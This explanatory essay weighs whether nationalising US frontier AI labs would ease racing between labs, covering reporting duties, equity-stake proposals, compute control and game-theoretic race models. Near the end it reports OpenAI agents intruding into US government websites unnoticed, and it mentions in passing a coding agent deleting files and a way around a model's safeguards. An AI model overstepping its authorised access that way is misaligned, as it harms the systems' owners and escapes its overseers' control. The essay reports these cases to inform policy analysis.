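# Nationalising Frontier AI Labs: Would It Solve the Coordination Problem or Create New Risks?

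## What it means to nationalise an AI lab

Nationalisation is a government's takeover of a private company or industry. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, oil fields and failing banks. People in the United States now debate whether to nationalise frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them.

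People want a takeover for different reasons. Some worry that the labs are racing, so each has a reason to skimp on safety work and none can slow down alone without falling behind. Others mostly want the public to share the profits, while defence and intelligence agencies want assured access to the models. In June 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued for doing so. They complain that both labs began as a safeguard against reckless corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives as everyone else.

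All of this goes under one word, and the plans behind the word would do very different things to a lab.

### What a lab does and what it owns

To make a model, a lab runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The finished numbers, of which there are billions or more, are the model weights. The lab then trains the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, and staff test it for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers. After that, the lab usually sells access to the model. Customers send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on servers the lab controls.

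A government nationalising an AI lab would have to decide which parts of it to take. Labs rent much of their compute (chips, data centres and power) from a few large cloud companies, so a state could take over that compute without taking over the lab. If it took over only the lab, it would get rental contracts for much of the compute instead of the hardware. The model weights are a file, which a state could copy while leaving the lab with the original. But a copy provides only the current model. Developing the next one depends on staff who know what works in training, and because much of that knowledge is unwritten, the state could lose it if they quit.

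Customers, or investors who expect customers, pay for everything else. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (2026). Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially in June to go public, with OpenAI hoping for a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Google DeepMind is a different sort of target because it is a division of Alphabet and has no separately traded shares.

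### Who decides now

Executives at an AI lab decide when to start a training run, how much compute to use and when the model is ready to sell. For years, executives in the United States had more or less the final say on all three, but during 2026 they lost it for releases.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) traces the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the general public and gave it only to selected technology firms and maintainers of critical software. By doing so, Anthropic conceded that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. In June a presidential executive order set up a voluntary 30-day process for labs to show the government their unreleased models, and rejected any licensing scheme. Around the same time, though, the government ordered a temporary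 restriction on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, over a reported way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had apparently raised the concern.

OpenAI had a similar experience. Washington delayed its GPT-5.6 model, as Tom's Hardware reported. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "many changes" the company had made during talks with US officials, according to Fortune's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026). Some AI executives reportedly now think the government expects early access whatever the order's wording. Nobody had settled who has authority to delay or restrict a model. Labs, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the Fable 5 decision.

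### Ownership, control and merger

Nationalisation means that a government takes ownership of a lab, or takes enough control that the owners no longer make the main decisions. The definition includes control because a state can run a company without taking any of its shares. In September 2008 the US government did roughly this with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A federal regulator took over the powers of their boards and managers, and private investors kept their shares but lost their say in how the companies were run.

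Consolidation means merging several AI projects, or their computing power, into one. It can happen without government involvement, as when Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023.

Any proposal to nationalise AI labs raises three separate questions: who would own the labs, who would control their decisions, and whether the labs would remain separate. The answer to one can change without changing the others.

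- **Ownership without control.** In 2025 the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for funding. It got no seat on the board.
- **Control without ownership.** The Fable 5 restriction is a small, temporary example. China offers a larger one. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering": officials direct private AI firms through model registration, data rules, the allocation of compute and Communist Party channels. With so many tools to hand Beijing has less need to seize anything, and a seizure might drive off the researchers who make the firms useful.
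- **Ownership and control without merger.** China's three big telephone companies all belong to the state, and they compete for the same subscribers.

A government could take full ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic and still run them as rivals, which would nationalise both without consolidating them. Public ownership would let the government make the labs' decisions jointly but wouldn't oblige it to. The takeover that Schneier and Sanders propose would also cover only two companies, leaving Google, Meta and xAI outside government ownership with their own reasons to hurry.

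### From reporting duties to seizure

A government can take many degrees of control over a private company without seizing it, and most of the actual change has happened in this range. Soft nationalisation is growing government control over privately owned labs through reporting duties, contracts, access rules and release decisions. The term comes from *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024). The paper disputed a forecast published that year in *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that Washington would gather all frontier research into a "Manhattan Project for AI". Cheng and Katzke expected the government to act more gradually, choosing from many separate policy measures and using stronger ones as its security worries grew. They offered this as a prediction and did not recommend any of the measures.

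They sort the levers into thirteen sets, most of which run from mild to severe. Six of the sets show the range:

| What the lever acts on | Mild version | Severe version | Precedents that Cheng and Katzke cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Labs send the government live data on usage and incidents | Government liaisons work inside the lab | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Management | Officials advise the lab's leaders | Officials choose executives and fill the board | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
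| Joint projects | Agencies sign one-off contracts | A federal agency absorbs labs or teams | Palantir's contracts; Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works |
| Development | Labs report large training runs | Labs need a licence, or face a ban above some threshold | Drug approval; the moratorium on gain-of-function research |
| Customers | Labs disclose their major customers | One government agency distributes all advanced AI | Federal management of uranium |
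| Uses | Labs report misuse | Labs need a licence for certain uses, and some uses are illegal | Banks' suspicious activity reports; the EU's list of prohibited AI practices |

The other seven sets deal with compute, staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity, containment of models, shareholding and tax.

Cheng and Katzke concede that the boundary between regulation and nationalisation is unclear somewhere along this range. The definition of nationalisation helps a little. A lab that must report a training run still decides whether to do it. If the lab needs a licence, the government can veto the run, but the company still decides what to propose. Once officials appoint the executives, the government has taken over the decision, regardless of who owns the shares.

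They expected the range to stop short of full takeover partly because American policymakers credit private competition with the country's lead in AI and would fear losing it. The companies' size was another obstacle. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were closely integrated with the rest of their business. Nvidia, which made most of the chips, was worth $3 trillion. They also thought the government could meet its national security goals more easily by combining lighter measures.

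The argument from ideology has weakened most, because an administration that takes a tenth of Intel and muses about shares in AI companies is less attached to free markets than Cheng and Katzke assumed. The argument from size is stronger for Google than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are stand-alone companies that a state could at least buy or seize whole. Whether less drastic measures would be enough depends on how frightened the government is. All these reasons depend on AI being an important but fairly normal industry. If officials came to believe that a system far beyond human ability was close and dangerous, compensation claims and shareholder lawsuits would probably not stop them for long. Cheng and Katzke allow for this, since they describe total nationalisation as a last resort and warn against betting on any one scenario.

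The Cairo Review divides the United States' path to nationalisation into stages. The first is visibility, through reports, evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, where the government has a say over certain releases and who may use them. The third is operational integration, which involves classified versions of models and priority access to chips and power. The last is outright seizure, reserved for a crisis or for when all the earlier stages have failed.

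The United States hasn't moved through these levels of control in order. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to require developers to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. By mid-2026 labs were again showing models to the government, but voluntarily, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government had by then restricted one model and delayed another, even though this lighter form of oversight was still optional.

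Some operational integration has also begun. Anthropic's Claude was already running in classified settings when the company fell out with the Pentagon over military uses, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Formal nationalisation has got only as far as draft language in a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as an early sign of contingency planning.

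The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way and that a formal takeover is not close. That seems right, but nearly all of the government's new influence is over the release of models. As far as the public record shows, companies still choose what to train and when, and a good part of the race happens at that stage, before any official sees a model.

### The Sanders bill

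Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. It would place a one-time tax on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Chipmakers and data-centre operators would therefore owe the tax along with the labs.

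Companies would pay in newly issued shares, enough of them that the Treasury ends up with half. The arithmetic is simple. If a company has N shares and the state is to hold a fraction s of the enlarged total, the company must issue

x = sN / (1 − s)

new shares. For s = 0.5 that gives x = N, so the company doubles its share count and every existing owner's stake falls by half. The state would receive half of each class of share, which means that founders couldn't keep control through special stock with extra votes. Later share issues, including those to employees, would trigger the same tax again, so the public stake would stay at half. A company that underpaid would face a penalty worked out at 60 percent.

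The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment pool that the state owns. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion, enough for a first yearly payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would appoint them, with Senate approval, from lists that congressional leaders supply, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allow. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this reduced profit.

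This comes very close to nationalisation. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a shareholder majority, and it would need very little private support to pass a measure. But it could not run a lab if all the private shareholders voted against it. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Reuters that a tax payable in stock, as two law professors had proposed it, would not give the government a controlling stake. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", attacked the plan and warned against nationalisation.

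The labs would almost certainly still race, because the bill is written to keep them competing. A provision headed "No coordination among competitors" bars the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct or has the effect of coordinating it. Suppose the commissioners thought OpenAI was releasing models too fast. They could push for a slower schedule there on grounds of public safety. But if they pushed for the same schedule at Anthropic, so that neither company lost ground, that would look a lot like coordination. A court might decide that a shared safety pause isn't "competitive conduct", but the commissioners would be taking a legal risk, and their duty to promote fair competition wouldn't help their case.

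This is hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he told reporters voting shares would let people prevent developments that harm them. Slowing one lab at a time mostly lets another take the lead. The bill would also make companies separate their AI work from their other businesses within 90 days. Alphabet would have to part with DeepMind, which would then compete without the profits from Google's search business. Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

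### President Trump's equity stakes

On 5 June 2026, a few days after Sanders first floated his plan, President Trump told reporters that the American public might become a partner in the big AI companies. Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) reported that industry supporters were considering stakes of 1 to 5 percent and that Altman had been promoting the idea to the administration for a year. There was no bill, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism either.

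By early July, OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, and Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share. The proposal followed the example of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

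A stake of this size would make the government a part-owner, as a pension fund is, but would not let it outvote the other shareholders. Days before the 5 percent figure came out, the US government had also shown that it could delay an OpenAI model without owning any shares, so the stake would bring it money but very little extra control. The labs would remain separate companies under their current managers and would race each other as before.

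Labs might even race a bit harder if the government held shares in them. Axios noted that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a release. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, similarly complained to Reuters that copying the Intel deal would make the government care more about whether its investment pays off and less about protecting the public interest. If every lab gave up the same 5 percent, officials would have little reason to favour one company over another, but the government would still profit from all of them growing quickly. It is hard to say how much this would matter in practice. A tiny stake in a huge company is worth a lot of money, but a government has stronger reasons than dividends for wanting its AI industry to do well. The Sanders bill has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its yearly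 payments to citizens would rise and fall with the value of the labs.

### Taking the compute and leaving the company

Suppose a government takes control of every large AI data centre in the country but acquires no shares in the labs and appoints no executives. OpenAI and Anthropic still belong to their investors and keep their staff, brands and existing model weights. But they need an official to grant them computing time before they can train a new frontier model or serve an old one to millions of customers.

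A state that takes the chips a lab relies on has nationalised the lab in the sense that matters, because the owners no longer make the main decisions. This is true even though the lab's ownership has not changed and, in many cases, the chips would come from a cloud company rather than the lab. Such a plan therefore gives the state more control over the labs than one that takes half their shares.

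Whether the labs would still race depends on how the government allocates computing time. If it pools everything for one training run and has the companies' researchers work on it together, the race between domestic labs ends. This is consolidation of compute, even though the companies still formally exist. If it gives each lab a fixed and equal quota, the labs can no longer outspend one another, but they can still compete to get more out of each chip, and a lab that found a better training method would have good reason to use it quickly and keep it secret. If the government gives the most time to whichever lab shows the best results, the labs will compete for that time. This competition could be fiercer than the old one, because a lab that fell behind couldn't go to private investors for more chips.

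None of these allocation rules would bind a lab in another country or an American lab that had moved its training to data centres abroad.

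## The coordination problem, and how far one national project would solve it

AI developers have a coordination problem when all of them would be better off if everyone took more care, but each has reason to take less. Both conditions are necessary, because labs that all preferred a fast race would be getting what they wanted, even if outsiders objected, and a lab that could slow down without losing ground could do so on its own.

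The smallest version has two labs that each choose to be careful or to hurry. The scores here are made up:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 1, B scores 4 |
| Lab A hurries | A scores 4, B scores 1 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

Lab A scores one point more by hurrying, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for B. So both hurry and score 2, although both would score 3 if neither hurried. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies it to two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Both countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they see in hurrying.

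A small change to the scores makes the problem much easier. Suppose a lab that hurries alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because an accident would wipe out its own gains along with everyone else's. Lab A would then prefer to be careful if B is careful, and to hurry only if B hurries. Both could stay careful indefinitely, as long as each was confident that the other would. In the original version, somebody has to change the labs' incentives or take the decision away from them, whereas here inspections might be enough. The case for nationalisation therefore depends partly on which version better describes the labs' real situation.

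Neither version addresses how to build a safe system, which is a technical problem. If a single developer had no rivals and no deadline, any remaining danger would be technical. The developer might not know how to make a very capable model pursue its intended goals (researchers call this alignment), or how to check whether it does. The coordination problem is the extra danger that comes from hurrying. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Merging Anthropic with OpenAI wouldn't supply that plan, though it might allow more time to look for one.

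There are also two races, one among American labs and one between the United States and other countries, mainly China. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A government can merge the labs on its own territory, but it can't merge them with labs in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the race with China as the reason for not pausing at all: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

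### Why the labs haven't slowed down by themselves

By September 2026 the labs' leaders were publicly calling for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside every lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Berkowitz, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), reported that on 12 September the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

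In theory, any of the companies could have slowed down immediately. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump stood in the way. This is roughly what one would expect in a coordination problem, where each company wants a slower race but none wants to be the only one to slow down.

The labs may be less willing to accept rules than their public statements suggest. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A lab that wanted rules for everybody would have little reason to fight audits that would presumably cover its rivals too. The labs' public statements are some evidence of a coordination problem,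 but how they respond to actual bills is probably better evidence of how much restraint they would accept.

Even sincere labs face a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law. Nine days after the four endorsements, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the companies had coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers. Amodei had already acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption to work on safety.

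Unlike a private pact, a merged national project would avoid this obstacle because it would have no domestic competitor to conspire with. But Congress could also avoid it by setting one speed limit for every lab, since labs obeying a statute wouldn't need a private agreement.

So far they have neither. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). By December Amodei had written a second essay with principles for legislation. One is a speed limit meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

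### Racing to the precipice

The model behind much of the later work on AI races is a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Three numbers matter for each team:

- **Capability (c)** is how good the team is at building AI. The team can't choose it.
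- **Safety (s)** is how much care the team takes, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety. The team does choose this.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much the team minds another team winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

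A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so a weaker team can win by skimping on safety. For example, a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2 scores 0.4, which beats the 0.1 scored by a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.7. The winning team then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Teams can anticipate this, and the more capable ones cut their own safety in response. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In every version they solve, the most capable team still wins, but with less safety than it would have chosen without rivals.

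The case where everyone knows everyone's capability is the easiest to work through. Say the leader is ahead of its rival by D and chooses safety s. The rival can overtake only by giving up enough safety to make up for its lower capability, so it has to go just below s − D. It has two options:

- **Overtake.** The rival wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − D. That outcome is worth 1 to the rival, so overtaking is worth s − D.
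- **Stay behind.** The leader wins, and its AI works with probability s. That outcome is worth only 1 − e to the rival, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e).

The rival stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to

s ≤ D / e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most D/e, capped at 1. If it chooses that maximum, the probability of disaster is 1 − D/e. The leader can be more careful when its lead is long and less careful when its rival hates losing, because such a rival will accept more danger to win. If neither is ahead, the maximum safety level is 0.

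Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the leads that chance might produce. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Having fewer teams lowers the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But reducing the enmity between teams lowers it about as much. With known capabilities and full enmity, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 83% to 67%. Keeping all five teams and halving the enmity between them cuts it by the same amount.

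### A rival at home and a rival abroad

In the original model, every team has the same enmity towards every other team. Armstrong and colleagues mention varying enmity only as a possible refinement, but analysing nationalisation requires it, because OpenAI presumably minds losing to Anthropic less than China's government minds losing to the United States. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, extends the model by giving each rival its own enmity.

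A leading American lab is 0.1 ahead of its domestic rival, whose enmity is 0.3. To stay ahead of that rival, the lab must keep its safety at or below 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. It is also 0.4 ahead of a foreign rival whose enmity is 0.9, which gives a limit of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. The lab has to stay ahead of both, so the lower limit applies, and its safety is 0.33 and the risk of disaster is 67%.

If the government merges the two American labs, only the foreign limit is left, so safety can rise to 0.44 and the risk falls to 56%.

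The domestic half of this race exactly fits the definition of a coordination problem. If there were no foreign rival and both American labs chose total safety, the leader would be certain to win and succeed, which is worth 1 to the leader and 0.7 to the other lab. In equilibrium they get 0.33 and 0.23. Both would prefer the careful outcome, but it isn't stable, because the other lab could drop its safety to just under 0.9, win, and get almost 0.9 instead of 0.7. The leader would then cut its own safety a little, and the two would keep undercutting each other.

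The merger removes 11 percentage points of risk and leaves 56, all of which comes from the foreign race. How much a merger helps is quite sensitive to the numbers:

- If the lead over the domestic rival had been 0.2, the domestic limit would have been 0.67. The foreign rival would already have been setting the pace, and merging the American labs would have gained nothing.
- If something short of a merger cut the domestic rival's enmity from 0.3 to 0.2, the domestic limit would rise to 0.5. The foreign limit of 0.44 would then apply, so the risk would be 56%, exactly as with the merger.
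- If the merger led the foreign state to speed up and cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.3, the limit would fall back to 0.33 and the whole gain would disappear. A merger that lengthened the American lead by pooling compute would have the opposite effect.

The percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. The example shows that ending the domestic race helps only until the foreign race becomes the tighter constraint, and that other ways of easing the domestic race can help just as much.

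### Would a merger end the race at home?

The example assumes that merging the labs removes the domestic rival. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, but possibly not by much.

One reason is that teams inside a single project can race each other, even under public ownership. The United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two were rivals over warhead designs for decades. An AI project that combined OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers might well end up with two groups competing for the next big training run.

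Still, this kind of rivalry seems much easier to control. A director can see both teams' work and stop both at once, and neither team goes bankrupt if the other's model is better. A merger makes slowing down possible, but a director who likes the competition, or who rewards whichever team shows results first, may not want to.

A government could restrain several labs through regulation instead of merging them. Belfield (2024) describes how in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. At first, labs would notify regulators of large training runs. Later, they would also submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they would need approval to start one. Auditors would check data centres for secret runs, and regulators would decide whether a finished model could go on sale. A company that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

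Approval before training matters most here, because much of the racing is over by the time a model is ready for release. If every lab needed permission to start a run, and the regulator applied the same standard to all, no lab would fall behind by waiting. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme relies on frontier training continuing to need huge, visible data centres. Better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make evasion easier. But a nationalised project would have a similar difficulty with anyone who trained a powerful model outside it.

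Competition can also reward safety. Hadshar and Davidson note that rival labs have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Labs may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which are safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says Anthropic has tried from the beginning to start one. This sometimes works. For example, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

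Customers will leave a lab whose coding agent deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether a model would behave well if it were far more capable, or whether the lab rushed its tests. Amodei himself now argues that competing on safety isn't enough and that the labs must also slow down. He is the person most associated with the idea of competing on safety, so his view is fairly strong evidence that market pressure alone won't be enough.

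Forethought judged in December 2024 that it was "pretty feasible" to regulate away the worst effects of racing between Western projects. Two years later, no American law limits the speed of development. A merger would very likely reduce domestic racing from its present level, but it would have only a small advantage over a binding rule for all labs. Much of that advantage is that a merged project is easier to monitor than five companies.

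### How much a common speed limit would gain

Several economists have built models of the AI race in the past year, some of which allow a more direct comparison between merging labs and binding them to one rule. Gan models the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but a slower lab collects its profits later and is less likely to win the biggest commercial prize.

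The key quantity is how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. If one rule sets the pace for all labs, the month has to reduce the cumulative danger by at least r, the monthly rate at which labs discount future profit. For a lab in a race the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr because each lab considers only the danger from its own research, which is one Nth of the total. The second term is the pull of the prize. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times what it is under a common rule.

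Setting N to 1 leaves only r. A single domestic lab would therefore choose the same pace as several labs under a binding rule, so for this purpose a complete merger and a common speed limit are equivalent. Partial mergers help too:

| Arrangement | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
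| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

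Cutting the risk from 75% to 6% takes almost six years of near-total restraint on capability research. It's hard to imagine a government holding to that while another country caught up, and the model includes no other country. If politics allows only a year's delay, the risk is still 47%. The 75% figure is also an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

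Coordinating to slow down also helps only if safety research advances in the meantime. In a version of the model where safety researchers learn nothing as time passes, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down, because delay would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. A national project that used its freedom from competition to build data centres, and left its safety teams as they were, would therefore gain little from the merger.

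Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous, because each puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions to reach AGI first.

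Their results support consolidation in some circumstances. But they also find merit in a milder option, in which the government sets up its own project and puts safety ahead of speed, without taking over or closing the private labs. The public project would offer a safer route to AGI and could lead the private labs to be more careful.

### When labs might restrain each other

Even two selfish companies won't necessarily race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

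Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, either can sustain itself, as in the easier version of the two-lab example, and a government might only need to help the firms settle on restraint. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

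Coordination is harder when a firm can improve its models in secret before releasing them, because it can build a larger lead by the time its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Outside evaluators working in the labs could help rivals respond sooner, and might provide part of the benefit expected from a merger.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. But teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut safety. It has no later round in which to reward restraint or punish cheating. Real labs release models every few months and watch each other constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to reality. Their result would be less relevant if one training run could settle the race.

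*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races by having participants choose between safe and unsafe development. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The same temptation drives the Armstrong model, where the leader cuts safety because the follower might. A laboratory game is very different from a company's decisions about safety, but the finding suggests that a regulator should worry about the second-placed lab at least as much as the leader.

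Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may rush to deploy when being first gives them an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar, but may also hold back and let a rival take the risk of experimenting. A merger would remove the incentive to wait as well as the incentives to rush.

### What the models leave out

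The biggest omission for this debate is the connection between the race among domestic labs and the race between countries. Gan's labs have no foreign competitors. Abraham and colleagues model two countries and assume that each already directs its own firms, which is the control that nationalisation is supposed to create. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two identical players, and acknowledges in its limitations section that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. None of these models can show how merging domestic labs would change the international race. The example with two enmities connects the two races, but only by fixing the foreign rival's capability in advance.

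Not all models of states predict a race, though. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out conditions under which two self-interested countries could favour a moratorium, based on the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the countries and the harm from losing control of the technology. If those conditions held, the foreign limit in the example would be much less severe, and ending the domestic race would be worth more.

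Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any team can be completely safe if it gives up some speed, so in their model a merged project with no rivals would face no risk. But if the highest achievable safety level is 0.6, a 40% risk remains however well the labs coordinate. Their race also has a single finish line, whereas real labs release a series of models and can learn from small failures.

Finally, these models mostly treat a merger as a change in the number of teams and assume that motives stay the same. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profits and ignores the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A government might give that harm more weight than any company would, and proceed even more slowly. But it might also care more about military advantage, and could then decide to hurry even if it had the country's only frontier lab.

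## Whether a warning shot would lead to nationalisation

Researchers can use models of the AI race to compare merged labs with rival ones, but these models don't cover what would make a government merge them. Many people who expect a government takeover of the labs think a warning shot would cause it, meaning an AI incident or capability that is alarming enough to change policy but not so harmful that recovery is impossible. If an AI system shut down part of a power grid and engineers restored power within a day, that would probably count.

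A near miss, however dangerous, is a warning shot only if someone notices it. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without OpenAI noticing. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, and OpenAI confirmed them in late September. If nobody had looked, the intrusions would have changed nothing. A disaster beyond recovery isn't a warning shot either, because it would then be too late for nationalising the labs to help.

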